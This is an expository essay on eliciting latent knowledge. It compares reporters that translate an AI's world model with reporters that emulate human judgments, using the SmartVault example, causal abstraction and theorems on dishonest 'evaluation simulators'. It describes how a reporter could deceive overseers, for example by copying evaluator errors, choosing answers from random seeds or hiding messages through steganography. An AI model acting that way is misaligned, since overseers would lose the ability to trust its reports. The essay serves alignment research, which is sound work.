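# Observational and interventional tests for telling translation of human concepts from emulation of human error

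## Two maps from an AI's world model to human concepts

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what its internal model of the world contains, including facts that people cannot check for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its standard example. Much of the difficulty it describes is that people and AI systems may model the world with different variables. A person thinks in a coarse model, with variables such as "the diamond is in the vault". An AI system may predict the same world with a far finer model, and many of its variables may have no human name. To answer a question in human terms, the system needs some map from its model to the human one.

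Two kinds of map can connect an AI's world model to human concepts. A translating map sets each human variable according to how the AI model represents the state of the thing that variable refers to. An emulating map sets each human variable to whatever a person would infer from the evidence, mistakes included. The two maps agree wherever people judge correctly, so comparing a system's answers with human answers on ordinary data gives little evidence of which map it has learned. A stricter test also requires the map to commute with interventions, which means roughly that it still fits after someone changes a variable inside the AI model, even one that people cannot see.

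### The vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a diamond inside the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the actuators, so an AI system works them. Its core is a predictor, a neural network that takes camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure evaluates many sequences, and the vault carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate highest. Nobody has to understand the actions, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow.

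The weak point is that the ratings are of footage. Suppose a sequence of actions puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, and a thief then steals the real one. The predicted footage still looks perfect. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the same example with a photograph taped over the lens. Extra cameras help until some plan defeats those too. *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes sensor tampering in general as anything that decouples what people observe from the part of the world they care about.

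To forecast the footage correctly, though, the predictor presumably has to take the screen into account somewhere in its computation. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output attached to the same computation, which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it will also answer correctly in cases people cannot judge. Whether it does depends on which map it learned during training.

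### Causal models and interventions

A causal model describes a system by a set of variables and, for each variable that depends on others, a mechanism: a rule that fixes its value from the values of its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example. Three mechanisms run the grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
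- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The remaining variables (the gas connection, the knob, the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill) get their values from outside the model. With the gas connected, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and the meat on, the mechanisms give a flame of 3 and meat cooked to 3 (well done). If these outside values are uncertain, a probability distribution over them replaces the fixed settings, and the mechanisms turn it into a distribution over the other variables.

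To intervene on a variable, written do(X = x), is to set it from outside, overriding its mechanism and leaving all the other mechanisms unchanged. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting a low flame with a match amounts to do(Flame = 1). To compute the result, we replace the equation for Flame with Flame = 1 and solve again. The meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because an intervention changes a variable's effects and not its causes.

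Observing a value is different from setting it. A cook who notices a low flame can conclude that the gas is low, but not if she made the flame low herself. The survey *Causal Inference Meets Deep Learning* distinguishes conditioning on T = t, which is passive observation, from do(T = t), which sets T to t whatever its value was before. Two causal models can therefore give identical probabilities for all passive observations and still predict different results for an intervention.

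A latent variable is one that a model contains but that nobody observes directly. Latency is relative to the observer, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives Neptune as an example. Astronomers inferred the planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and it remained latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846. One observer can also estimate a latent variable better than another when both have the same data. In the paper's second example, a drone streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. Both receive the same data, and the true shapes of the objects around the drone are latent for both, but the drone may estimate those shapes much better because it can use laser readings that mean nothing to the operator.

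Friedl and colleagues count an answer as honest when it gives the most probable value under the agent's own model. The definition can be this simple because they assume that the agent's model and the true model of the environment have the same variables, and that questions refer to those variables unambiguously. They leave mismatched vocabularies for later work. When the vocabularies differ, defining honesty also requires a map from the agent's world model to human concepts.

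### Translating and emulating

Christiano and colleagues simplify the test case by supposing that the owner and the predictor both reason with Bayes nets, graphs in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on the variables with arrows into it. They concede that real networks are messier, but argue that a method that can handle those should also work in this simpler case.

The owner's net might have one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A translating reporter searches the points for the diamond, then looks up which of the owner's values covers those coordinates. An emulating reporter ignores the points and uses the original footage, the actions and the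 predicted footage to work out what a person who saw all three would believe. Christiano and colleagues named the two reporters the "direct translator" and the "human simulator". *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both names, while Friedl and colleagues prefer "evaluation simulator" for the emulating kind, since the grader need not be a person.

Christiano had already put the contrast into symbols earlier in 2021. In his notation a human model has four parts, (S, P, Ω, O):

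- S is the set of possible histories of the world as a person would describe them, for instance which solid objects there are and how they move.
- P is a probability distribution over S. It combines expectations about how things start out (cars on roads, fish in the sea) with expectations about how they change.
- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as videos.
- O is a function from S to Ω that gives what one would observe in each history.

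The AI's world model has the same form, (S', P', Ω, O'). Ω, the set of possible observations, has no prime because it is the same for the person and the AI.

The intended map, c, goes directly from S' to S. Given a state s' of the AI model, it returns the corresponding state in the human model. It might group clumps of matter into objects, or sort plants by the human taxonomy where the AI model uses a different one. It also drops details that the human model lacks. If only the AI model includes bacteria, c leaves them out, and in the human model Alice is sick for no predictable reason. To answer a question about some footage, a system that uses c infers the likely states in its own model, uses c to map them to human states, and reads the answer from those.

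The indirect map takes a detour through the observations:

c∗(s') = P(s | O(s) = O'(s'))

In this formula, O'(s') is what the camera would show in the AI state s'. The formula uses the human prior P to assign a probability to each human state that would show the same thing. The result is a probability distribution over human states, whereas c gives a single state. Because the AI state enters the formula only through O'(s'), any two AI states that look alike on camera get the same description in human terms, however much they differ off camera.

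In Christiano's example, there are two AI states. In one, a cat is really in the room, and in the other, someone has hacked the camera to show a cat. The human model can represent both situations. The intended map c sends the first state to "real cat" and the second to "hacked camera", whereas c∗ sends both to "real cat", the more probable explanation of the picture. The map c∗ is worrying because it uses only the human prior and the two observation functions, which are already available. The map c is an additional object, possibly a very complicated one, that training has to find.

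Christiano and colleagues also give a precise version, set in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor models every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 block, and they think in terms of objects, such as one of size five that moves diagonally. A translating map answers the question "is there such an object at this place and time?" by adding up the probabilities of all the cell histories that contain the matching pattern there. An emulating map extracts the counts from each cell history and gives the probability that a person would assign to the object after seeing those counts.

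### Two ways for a person to be wrong

An emulating map does harm only where human judgment fails, and human judgment can fail in two rather different places.

One source of human error is inference. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the vault's camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. A human observer studies the footage and the actions, thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody tampered with anything. The observer's model of the world wasn't missing anything. The observer would have understood the plan if the operator had explained it, and would have caught it by patiently checking all hundred vulnerabilities. The hacked camera that shows a cat also belongs here, although the human's reasoning may be faultless in that case. The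 human's model allows for a hack, but the evidence is misleading and the more likely explanation is false.

Error can also come from the human model itself. A sufficiently capable system might corrupt the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that no person knows, through actions that look innocuous. The human model then lacks the mechanism that matters, so even perfect reasoning within it gives the wrong answer. The human model can also contain a false mechanism. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who believe that miasma causes flu, while their AI's model includes viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the overseers blame miasma. The translation that Christiano and colleagues favour would agree, because something real produces such clusters of illness and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. If someone had poisoned the guests, "miasma" would be the wrong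 answer. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, and would not accept a case about miasma as a decisive failure of any method, because the overseers' concept is not detailed enough to support unambiguous statements.

An emulating map that copies an ideal reasoner instead of an ordinary one avoids many errors of inference, including the missed vulnerability, but it keeps any errors in the human model's mechanisms. The difference between these two kinds of error matters just as much for a test based on interventions, because such a test checks a map against those mechanisms. They are a reliable standard if the person merely reasoned badly, but not if the mechanisms themselves are wrong.

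### The vault in numbers

The following illustration, with invented numbers, shrinks the vault to a handful of yes-or-no variables, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. In the AI model:

- D' is 1 if the diamond is in the vault, which has probability 0.9.
- K is 1 if a screen with a picture of the diamond stands before the lens, which has probability 0.02, independently of D'.
- C' is 1 if the camera image shows a diamond. Its mechanism is C' = max(D', K): the image shows a diamond if there is a diamond, or a screen, or both.
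- H' is 1 if someone who opens the vault and feels for the diamond finds it. Its mechanism is H' = D', since the screen cannot fool a hand.

The human model has no screen. A diamond is present (D = 1) with probability 0.902, and both the image and an inspection always show whether it is there (C = D and H = D). A person would estimate 0.902 from a long record of images, because in the AI model the image lacks a diamond only when diamond and screen are both absent, which has probability 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.098. The human model therefore predicts the images exactly as well as the AI model does, even though it wrongly assumes that an image of a diamond always means a real one. The recorded data contain images but no inspections. Inspections would eventually reveal the error, because they find a diamond with probability 0.9 and sometimes contradict the image.

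In the AI model, observing an image of a diamond raises the probability that the diamond is there from 0.9 to 0.9/0.902, or about 0.998. If someone instead splices a still picture of the diamond into the feed, which is the intervention do(C' = 1), the probability stays at 0.9 because the forced image is not evidence about the diamond.

Images and inspections are the same things in both models, so every map below sets C to C' and H to H'. The maps differ in how they treat D.

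The translating map sets D = D', so it requires the AI model to contain D'. The illustration assumes that it does, but a real model might not. *What Does The Natural Abstraction Framework Say About ELK*, another Alignment Forum post, points out that an efficient predictor might never compute what happens behind the screen, because the footage does not depend on it. One would then have to run the predictor's model of the world forward to get the answer.

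One emulating map, a small-scale version of Christiano's c∗, reads the camera feed and sets D = C'. In the human model, only D = 1 produces an image of a diamond, so a person who sees that image concludes with certainty that the diamond is there. This inference is valid, but the mechanism C = D is wrong, so the error is in the human model.

Another emulating map reads the scene that produces the feed and sets D = max(D', K). Christiano and colleagues encountered such a reporter when they considered penalising reporters for relying on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. In their example, a robber first tampers with the camera so that it will keep showing a safe diamond, then decides whether to steal the diamond. The tampering already determines what the owner will believe, so a reporter can use the state of the camera to answer that the diamond is safe, without consulting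 the video.

| Diamond D' | Screen K | Probability | Image C' | Inspection H' | D, translating map | D, feed-reading map | D, scene-reading map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.882 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.018 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.002 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The translating map differs from the emulating maps only when the vault is empty and the screen is up, which happens two times in a thousand. The two emulating maps agree throughout the table because the AI model's mechanism makes C' equal to max(D', K), so only an intervention on the image can separate them. If someone blanks the feed, written do(C' = 0), while the diamond is in the vault, the feed-reading map gives D = 0 and the scene-reading map gives D = 1.

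## Why agreement with human predictions cannot separate the two maps

An observational criterion tests a map by applying it to the AI model's states on naturally occurring cases and comparing its output with human answers or probabilities. The test does not change anything inside the model.

The weaker form of the criterion is met when the answers match. A person watches the footage and says whether the diamond is there, and the map passes if it gives the same answer. This is the test applied by the obvious way of training a reporter, which uses questions that people can answer with confidence.

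The stronger form of the test compares whole probability distributions. The human model gives a joint probability P(s, ω) to each pair of a world state s and an observation ω. A map also produces a joint distribution, which is how often s and ω occur together when the AI model generates the cases and the map describes them in human terms. The map passes if the two distributions are equal. This is much harder to pass, because people have many expectations that no single answer reveals. Christiano and colleagues discuss a version of this test called consistency. A person who believes that objects tend to stay put assigns at least a rough probability to a block still being where it was a moment ago. A reporter's answers over many cases should reproduce that probability.

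One might hope that an emulating map would fail at least one of these requirements. It can meet all of them.

### An exact fit

The map c∗ gives a probability distribution over human states. To get a single state from it, we can draw one at random according to those probabilities. The joint distribution then follows in four steps:

1. The AI model generates a state s', and with it an observation ω = O'(s'). Let P'(ω) be the total probability of all the AI states that produce ω.
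2. The emulating map takes ω and draws a human state s with probability P(s | ω), the human posterior (what a person should believe after seeing ω).
3. The pair (s, ω) therefore occurs with probability P(s | ω) P'(ω).
4. If the two models predict the same evidence, then P'(ω) = P(ω) for every ω, and so

P(s | ω) P'(ω) = P(s | ω) P(ω) = P(s, ω)

The last equality is the definition of conditional probability. The argument does not depend on what the AI's states are like, or on whether the human model describes them correctly. The human model in the vault example meets the condition in step 4 even though its mechanism is wrong, because observed data do not in general determine causal mechanisms.

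A translating map is not guaranteed to agree with the human model's predictions. Under it, the pair (s, ω) occurs with the probability the AI model gives to the states that c sends to s and that look like ω on camera. This equals P(s, ω) only if the human model has the right probabilities for the things its variables refer to. If it doesn't, the map does worse on the criterion because of the person's mistake.

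Equal evidence is not even necessary for emulation to come out on top. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. If Q(s, ω) is the joint distribution that a map produces, then

KL(Q ‖ P) = KL(P'(ω) ‖ P(ω)) + the average over ω of KL(Q(s | ω) ‖ P(s | ω))

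where the average uses the probabilities P'(ω). The term KL(P'(ω) ‖ P(ω)) compares the two models' predictions of the evidence, so it is the same for every map. The average is zero for sampling from the human posterior. No map can therefore score better on this measure than an emulating map that samples.

### Scoring the maps in the vault

In the vault, the recorded evidence is the camera image, C. These are the joint probabilities of diamond and image in the human model, which has no screen, and under the maps:

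| Diamond D | Image C | Human model | Translating map | Either emulating map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.098 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both emulating maps fit the human model exactly. The translating map gives probability 0.002 to "image but no diamond", an event to which the human model gives probability zero, so its KL divergence from the human model is infinite. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, is only 0.002.

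A consistency check on conditional probabilities has the same problem. In the human model, the camera has probability 0 of showing a diamond when the vault is empty. The translating map fails the check because it gives the correct probability, 0.002/0.1 = 0.02.

Tolerating small discrepancies to allow for human error does not separate the translating map from the emulating ones. A tolerance of 0.002 in total variation would let the translating map pass, but both emulating maps would pass at any tolerance because they fit the human predictions perfectly.

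A better-informed person doesn't separate the two maps either. Suppose the person knows about screens and has all the probabilities right. Then the human model also assigns 0.002 to "image but no diamond", and the translating map fits exactly. An emulating map that always answered "present" on seeing the image would now be off by 0.002. But an emulating map that samples from the person's posterior would answer "absent" in 0.002/0.902 of the cases with an image, or one in 451, and would also fit exactly. It picks those cases at random, so when it answers "absent", the vault nearly always contains a diamond. The criterion doesn't detect these errors because it compares only overall frequencies, which are correct.

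### When the two models expect different evidence

Sampling from the human posterior can leave traces if the person and the AI disagree about what the camera will show. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops the theft. The system has a 1 per cent chance of stopping the robber and a 1 per cent chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. But some plans include an innocuous-looking step, X, such as repeatedly reading one memory location, which can corrupt the camera. The AI puts the probability of tampering given X at 49 per cent. The person notices X but sees no significance in it, and still puts the probability at 1 per cent.

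When X occurs, the diamond looks safe about half the time, although the person expected this only 2 per cent of the time. The person has two explanations for a safe-looking diamond, tampering and a successful defence, and considers them equally likely. An emulating map has to attribute all such images to these explanations, so it reports tampering in about 25 per cent of the cases with X and a successful defence in another 25 per cent. It almost never reports both, whereas independent events would coincide in about 6 per cent of cases. A translating map reports tampering in 49 per cent of the cases with X and a successful defence in 1 per cent, and the two reports are not negatively correlated.

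Penalising reporters for unexplained negative correlations of this kind could therefore favour translation. Christiano and colleagues describe how a bad reporter could escape the penalty. It would start from the human posterior, look for groups of variables whose correlations would expose it, and shift its answers to cancel those correlations. Choosing the direction of each shift requires finding where the human model's predictions are wrong. Running the full predictor many times to find these errors could take more computation than translating honestly. But a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same errors, and running it would take almost no computation compared with a predictor a trillion times larger. The penalty therefore makes emulation harder without ruling it out, and it has no effect where the human model and the predictor predict the same evidence.

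### Mistakes in the labels

To count the effect of human error under the weaker criterion, suppose people label a million vault scenes by watching the feed. About 2,000 of their labels will be wrong, all for scenes with a screen up and no diamond. The translating map disagrees with those 2,000 labels, while both emulating maps agree with all one million. A training process that minimises disagreement will therefore favour an emulating map.

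Christiano and colleagues conclude that, in a sense, learning the translating map requires zero systematic error, since an emulating map can copy any systematic error and so achieve a lower loss. They are nevertheless fairly optimistic about this part of the problem, and suggest several remedies:

- Make the loss more forgiving. For each answer, generate an alternative, and penalise the original only if people judge it unambiguously worse. Arbitrary differences in how people phrase or round their answers then stop mattering. The drawback is that few predictions are unambiguously bad. If the diamond stays put, it is unclear whether a forecast of 10 per cent was worse than one of 90.
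- Train an AI critic to point out how a person might be mistaken. The person can then decline to label the doubtful cases.
- Learn from fewer examples. If 10,000 are enough to learn the translating map, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, whereas a billion examples without a single error would need a rate of around one in a billion. Christiano and colleagues warn that some ways of economising on data, such as letting the reporter share parameters with the predictor, might themselves favour emulation.
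- Look for the few examples that tip the balance towards emulation, and relabel them with more care or throw them out.

These remedies can work only if something other than the labels already makes training favor translation. If we remove every scene with a screen from the million, the remaining labels are all correct, and all three maps match them all.

### Two theorems about feedback

In June 2026, Friedl and colleagues proved theorems for both halves of this argument, the case where the feedback contains errors and the case where it contains none. They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with extra nodes for an agent's decisions and reward. Here the decision is an answer to a question about some variable Y. The reward can depend only on variables that the developers observe, so if they do not observe Y, they cannot reward an answer for matching Y itself.

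An honest answer can be false, because it only has to be the most probable value under the agent's own model. If a football referee trusts a linesman who is right 99 per cent of the time, and calls offside because the linesman says so, the referee is honest even when the linesman is wrong.

An evaluator forms a best guess about Y from what it can see, and gives a reward of 1 if the agent's answer matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator, the counterpart of the emulating map, always answers with that guess. An agent is robustly capable on a set of distributions if it acts optimally under each of them. Friedl and colleagues formally describe a change of distribution as an intervention on the environment that generates the cases. This leaves the agent's internal world model unchanged.

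Under Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable value of Y. A grader who hits the wrong button at random in one case out of ten makes no learnable mistakes, because the truth is still the best prediction of the verdict. A grader who sees only the vault's camera feed does make learnable mistakes if the agent can see both the empty vault and the screen, because the agent can then predict that the grader will say "present". If the agent also saw only the feed, its best guess would be "present" too, and the mistake would not be learnable.

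The grader need not have any false beliefs about how the world works. A grader who knows the exact probability of a screen will still say "present" on seeing the image, and will be right 450 times out of 451. The paper's reward formula assumes an evaluator with a correct world model, an assumption that Friedl and colleagues themselves call overly optimistic.

The proof takes a question on which the most likely verdict differs from the most likely truth. The reward goes to the answer that matches the verdict, so a capable agent gives that answer. To show that the agent doesn't believe it, the proof uses an earlier theorem by two of the co-authors, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They proved that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned a nearly accurate causal model of it. Such an agent knows which value of Y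 is more likely but reports a different one.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator gives perfect feedback on every training distribution but would make mistakes on some distribution outside training. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions, meaning that, for all the developers know, it might produce any of them. Under these assumptions, the strategy may produce an evaluation simulator.

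To prove this, Friedl and colleagues compare a goal that rewards the most probable true value of Y with one that rewards agreement with the evaluator. When the evaluator is always right, the same behaviour is optimal for both. An agent that pursues agreement everywhere is therefore also optimal for the goal of truth in training, so an indifferent strategy may produce it. On the distribution where the evaluator errs, this agent repeats the errors. In the paper's example, a model learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels. Even if every label is correct, the model can end up predicting what the engineer would say about code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find.

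Both theorems keep the assumption of shared, unambiguous variables and also assume that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. They therefore do not cover mismatched vocabularies, though it is hard to see how a mismatch would make honesty easier to train. Theorem 5.1 also adopts the conditions of Richens and Everitt's result: there is a single decision and a single reward, the answer cannot influence the parts of the environment that determine the reward, and some change of distribution must alter which answers are best. Under those conditions, the result holds for almost all environments.

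Theorem 5.2 relies mainly on indifference, the assumption that training might produce any agent that is optimal in training. If an evaluation simulator is one of those agents, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem shows that a simulator is possible but gives no estimate of how likely it is. Real training methods are biased towards some of the functions that fit the data equally well, for instance simpler ones. Nobody has shown that these biases favour honesty, and the emulating map may well be the simpler of the two.

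A training strategy can also stop being indifferent if it uses more than the agent's answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a network's internal computations. Another possibility is to intervene on those computations.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* still uses feedback, but it trains a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying reliability and tells the model which level of reliability applies. In deployment, it asks for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals submitted to a contest in early 2022, raises an objection to this general idea. A model trained on a series of increasingly careful overseers might learn to imitate an overseer who is somewhat better than any in the series but whom tampering can still fool. Labelling each example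 with the quality of its overseer helps to prevent this. But the model may then have learned only how the training data depend on the label, and could behave badly when given a label that the data-collection process could never have produced.

### Rewarding answers that vary with the predictor's state

Several entrants in the same contest proposed a more direct fix, which was to reward reporters whose answers vary more than the footage does. Their reasoning was that a translating map can tell a safe diamond from a well-hidden theft, while an emulating map that depends only on the footage cannot. The reward might depend on how hard the answers are to predict, or on how much they change when the predictor's internal state changes.

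The Alignment Research Center replies that a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed to choose arbitrarily among the possible worlds that a person would consider consistent with the footage, then answer as if the chosen world were the real one. Its answers would vary with the predictor's state, but the variation would be unrelated to the diamond.

The vault illustrates this if the person knows about screens. Suppose the AI model also tracks the air temperature so precisely that its last digits take 451 equally likely values, independent of everything else. When the image shows a diamond, the reporter answers "absent" if those digits have one particular value, and "present" otherwise. Someone who sees only the images finds these answers exactly as hard to predict as the translating map's, and their joint distribution with the images matches the human model exactly. But when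 the image shows a diamond, the reporter is wrong about 4.4 times in a thousand, twice as often as a reporter that always answers "present".

If the person has never heard of screens, only one world is consistent with the image, so every seed selects the same world. The translating map then receives a reward for variation and a penalty for departing from the human model. A reporter that answers "absent" at random, once in every 451 such images, receives the same reward and penalty. Where emulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating, adding a random seed does not change that.

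A more refined proposal rewards only useful variation. It trains a second AI to use the reporter's answers in some task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state, and rewards the reporter if the answers help. Arbitrary digits of the temperature could in principle carry information about that state, but an AI with limited computing power might be unable to extract it. The information in the translating map's answers is much easier to extract.

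The simplest way around this is steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text. A reporter could pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, or by using a private code to answer questions on which people have no opinion. Entrants proposed to block this by allowing only a few possible answers to each question and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The reporter would then have to hide its message in its choice of a complete description of the world that fits the footage and that a person would believe.

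The Alignment Research Center thinks this may sometimes be feasible. Some facts, like what is happening on the far side of the moon, are almost unconnected to anything else a person might ask about, so a reporter could set them freely. Questions about the moon are easy to leave out, but it is harder to leave out questions about tampering, which the footage also fails to settle and which are the reason for having a reporter. Still, the organisation considered the existence of such an efficient code a substantial further assumption. It gave prizes to proposals that only this counterexample could defeat, and honourable mentions to those that a plain random seed defeated.

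A person could not take the place of the second AI in these proposals. Rewarding a reporter for being useful to a person would make matters worse, because people use what they are told to make predictions with their own model. Suppose the diamond is gone from the vault, but a screen in front of the camera shows it still in place. If the reporter tells the owner that the diamond is gone, she will wrongly expect the camera to show an empty pedestal. The false report that the diamond is safe would have led her to the right prediction.

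## What it means for a map to commute with interventions

The tests so far compare a map's output with human judgments of cases that nobody has disturbed. An interventional criterion adds cases in which someone changes a variable inside the AI model, and compares the result with what the human model predicts for the corresponding change. Applying it takes two maps. The state map, τ, turns each state of the AI model into a state of the human model. The intervention map, ω, gives the human-level intervention that each fine-grained change counts as. (The symbol is standard, and unrelated to the ω that stood for an observation above.)

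### Two routes to one prediction

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) supplied the basic definition. The human model is an exact transformation of the AI model if

τ(P'[i]) = P[ω(i)] for every allowed intervention i

Here P'[i] is the AI model's distribution over its states after intervention i, and P[j] is the human model's distribution after the human-level intervention j. Applying τ to a distribution gives each human state the total probability of the AI states that τ sends to it.

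There are two ways to get from a fine-grained intervention to a prediction in human terms. We can carry out the intervention in the AI model, let its effects play out, and describe the result in human terms. Or we can first describe the intervention in human terms and then carry it out in the human model. The map commutes with interventions if both ways always give the same distribution.

The translating map in the vault example satisfies the equation for one intervention and violates it for another. It sets D = D', C = C' and H = H', and ω sends do(D' = d) to do(D = d).

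- Put the diamond in the vault, do(D' = 1). In the AI model, the image then shows a diamond and an inspection finds one, with or without a screen. The mapped result is D = C = H = 1 with certainty. In the human model, do(D = 1) also makes C and H equal to 1, so the two routes agree.
- Take the diamond out, do(D' = 0). In the AI model, a screen is still up with probability 0.02, so the mapped result includes an image of a diamond 2 per cent of the time. In the human model, do(D = 0) never produces such an image. The two routes disagree.

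The disagreement comes from the human mechanism C = D, not from the map. The equation tests τ, ω and the human model together, so we cannot tell from a failure which of them to change.

Changing nothing counts as an intervention, called the null intervention. If ω maps it to the null intervention in the human model, the equation becomes τ(P') = P. This is the observational comparison of whole distributions, except that it also covers inspections, which are missing from the recorded data.

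Sometimes only observational data are available. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) use such data to learn linear maps between causal models by minimising the KL divergence between the two distributions. For normally distributed variables with mean zero, reversing the sign of every coarse variable leaves the fit unchanged, so the best map is never unique. They therefore do not guarantee that the map they find is the true one, and they can count on consistency under interventions only if it is.

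Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example in which the equation fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and experiments with different diets reached opposite conclusions about its effect. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. A diet that adds 20 units of LDL and a diet that adds 20 units of HDL count as the same intervention on the total, but they move the risk in opposite directions. The coarse model gives that intervention a single effect, so it must be wrong about at least one diet. More generally, if ω sends several fine-grained interventions to the same human one, the equation requires their results to be the same in human terms.

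### What a fine-grained change counts as

The definition requires every human intervention under consideration to have at least one fine-grained counterpart under ω, so that each human intervention corresponds to something one could do to the underlying system. It also requires ω to preserve order. For example, do(D' = 1, C' = 0) includes do(D' = 1), so the human counterpart of the first must include the human counterpart of the second.

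Without the condition on order, the equation can hold even when interventions are paired absurdly. In an example from Rubenstein and colleagues, X1 varies at random and X2 always equals −X1, so their sum is always 0. In the coarse model, the variable Y, which stands for the sum, has the same distribution as X1. One could pair no intervention on the fine model with do(Y = 0), and pair do(X2 = 0), which makes the sum equal X1, with no intervention on the coarse model. All the distributions would match, but the coarse model would represent the undisturbed system as one under intervention.

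Even with both conditions, a free choice of τ or ω can make the test vacuous. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) remove the freedom in ω by deriving it from τ. They apply τ to every conceivable AI state in which X = x, including states that the mechanisms would never produce. If the result is exactly the set of human states in which certain human variables have certain values, do(X = x) counts as setting those variables to those values. Otherwise, the intervention has no human counterpart and is excluded from the test.

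In the vault, the translating map sends the AI states with D' = 0 to all the human states with D = 0, so do(D' = 0) counts as do(D = 0). Raising the screen, do(K = 1), counts as the null intervention, because the AI states with K = 1 map to all the human states and so fix no human variable. For the equation to hold, the human model's ordinary predictions would therefore have to be correct for a vault with the screen up. This condition is hard to meet because the screen changes what the camera shows.

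Beckers and Halpern discuss the same difficulty for an object in the earth's gravity. The fine model contains the object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse model contains its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass is compatible with any pair of energies, so it counts as the null intervention, but doubling the mass doubles both energies. They therefore disallow interventions on the mass alone and keep those that set all three variables together. A similar restriction in the vault would rule out interventions on the screen alone, but those interventions might show whether a map follows the diamond or the picture.

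### One cell of variables for each human variable

A constructive abstraction limits the choice of τ as well. Beckers and Halpern introduced the term, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a version for deterministic models such as neural networks. It has three ingredients:

- Cells. We sort the variables of the fine model into cells that do not overlap. Each human variable gets one cell with at least one variable in it, and a leftover cell, which may be empty, holds the variables that the human model ignores.
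- Values. For each human variable, a function turns the values in its cell into a value of that variable. Together these functions make up τ.
- Interventions. Setting all the variables in a cell counts as setting the human variable to whatever value the function gives. This fixes ω.

The human model is a constructive abstraction of the fine one if the equation holds for every intervention of this kind. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) describes constructive abstraction as perhaps the paradigmatic notion of causal abstraction, and exact transformation as perhaps the weakest.

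Beckers and Halpern use an election as a simple example, as do Lorenz and Tull. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements, and 99 people then vote for or against a proposal. The coarse model replaces the individual votes with totals for three groups of 33 voters, and the exact final count with the winning side. Each group of votes is a cell. Setting all 33 votes in a group so that 20 are in favour counts as setting the group's total to 20. Changing one person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model, because it leaves the rest of the cell as it was. The abstraction works because the winner depends only on each group's total. If one voter's ballot counted twice, two ways of reaching a total of 20 could produce different winners, and the equation would fail as it does for cholesterol.

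The two versions differ on leftover variables. Beckers and Halpern keep the ω they derive from τ, so changing a leftover variable counts as doing nothing and must make no difference in human terms. Geiger and colleagues give such a change no human counterpart, so their equation does not constrain it. K is a leftover variable for the translating map, so whether raising the screen tests that map depends on whose definition one adopts.

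The vault's three maps use the AI model's variables as follows:

| Map | Variables used for D | Variables used for C | Variables used for H | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | D' | C' | H' | K |
| Feed-reading | C' | C' | H' | D', K |
| Scene-reading | D', K | C' | H' | none |

The feed-reading map uses C' for both the image and the diamond, which violates the rule that cells must be disjoint. If the map were allowed, the test could never check the human belief that blanking the picture leaves the diamond where it is. Any change to C' would change both C and D, so no fine-grained intervention would count as do(C = 0) on its own.

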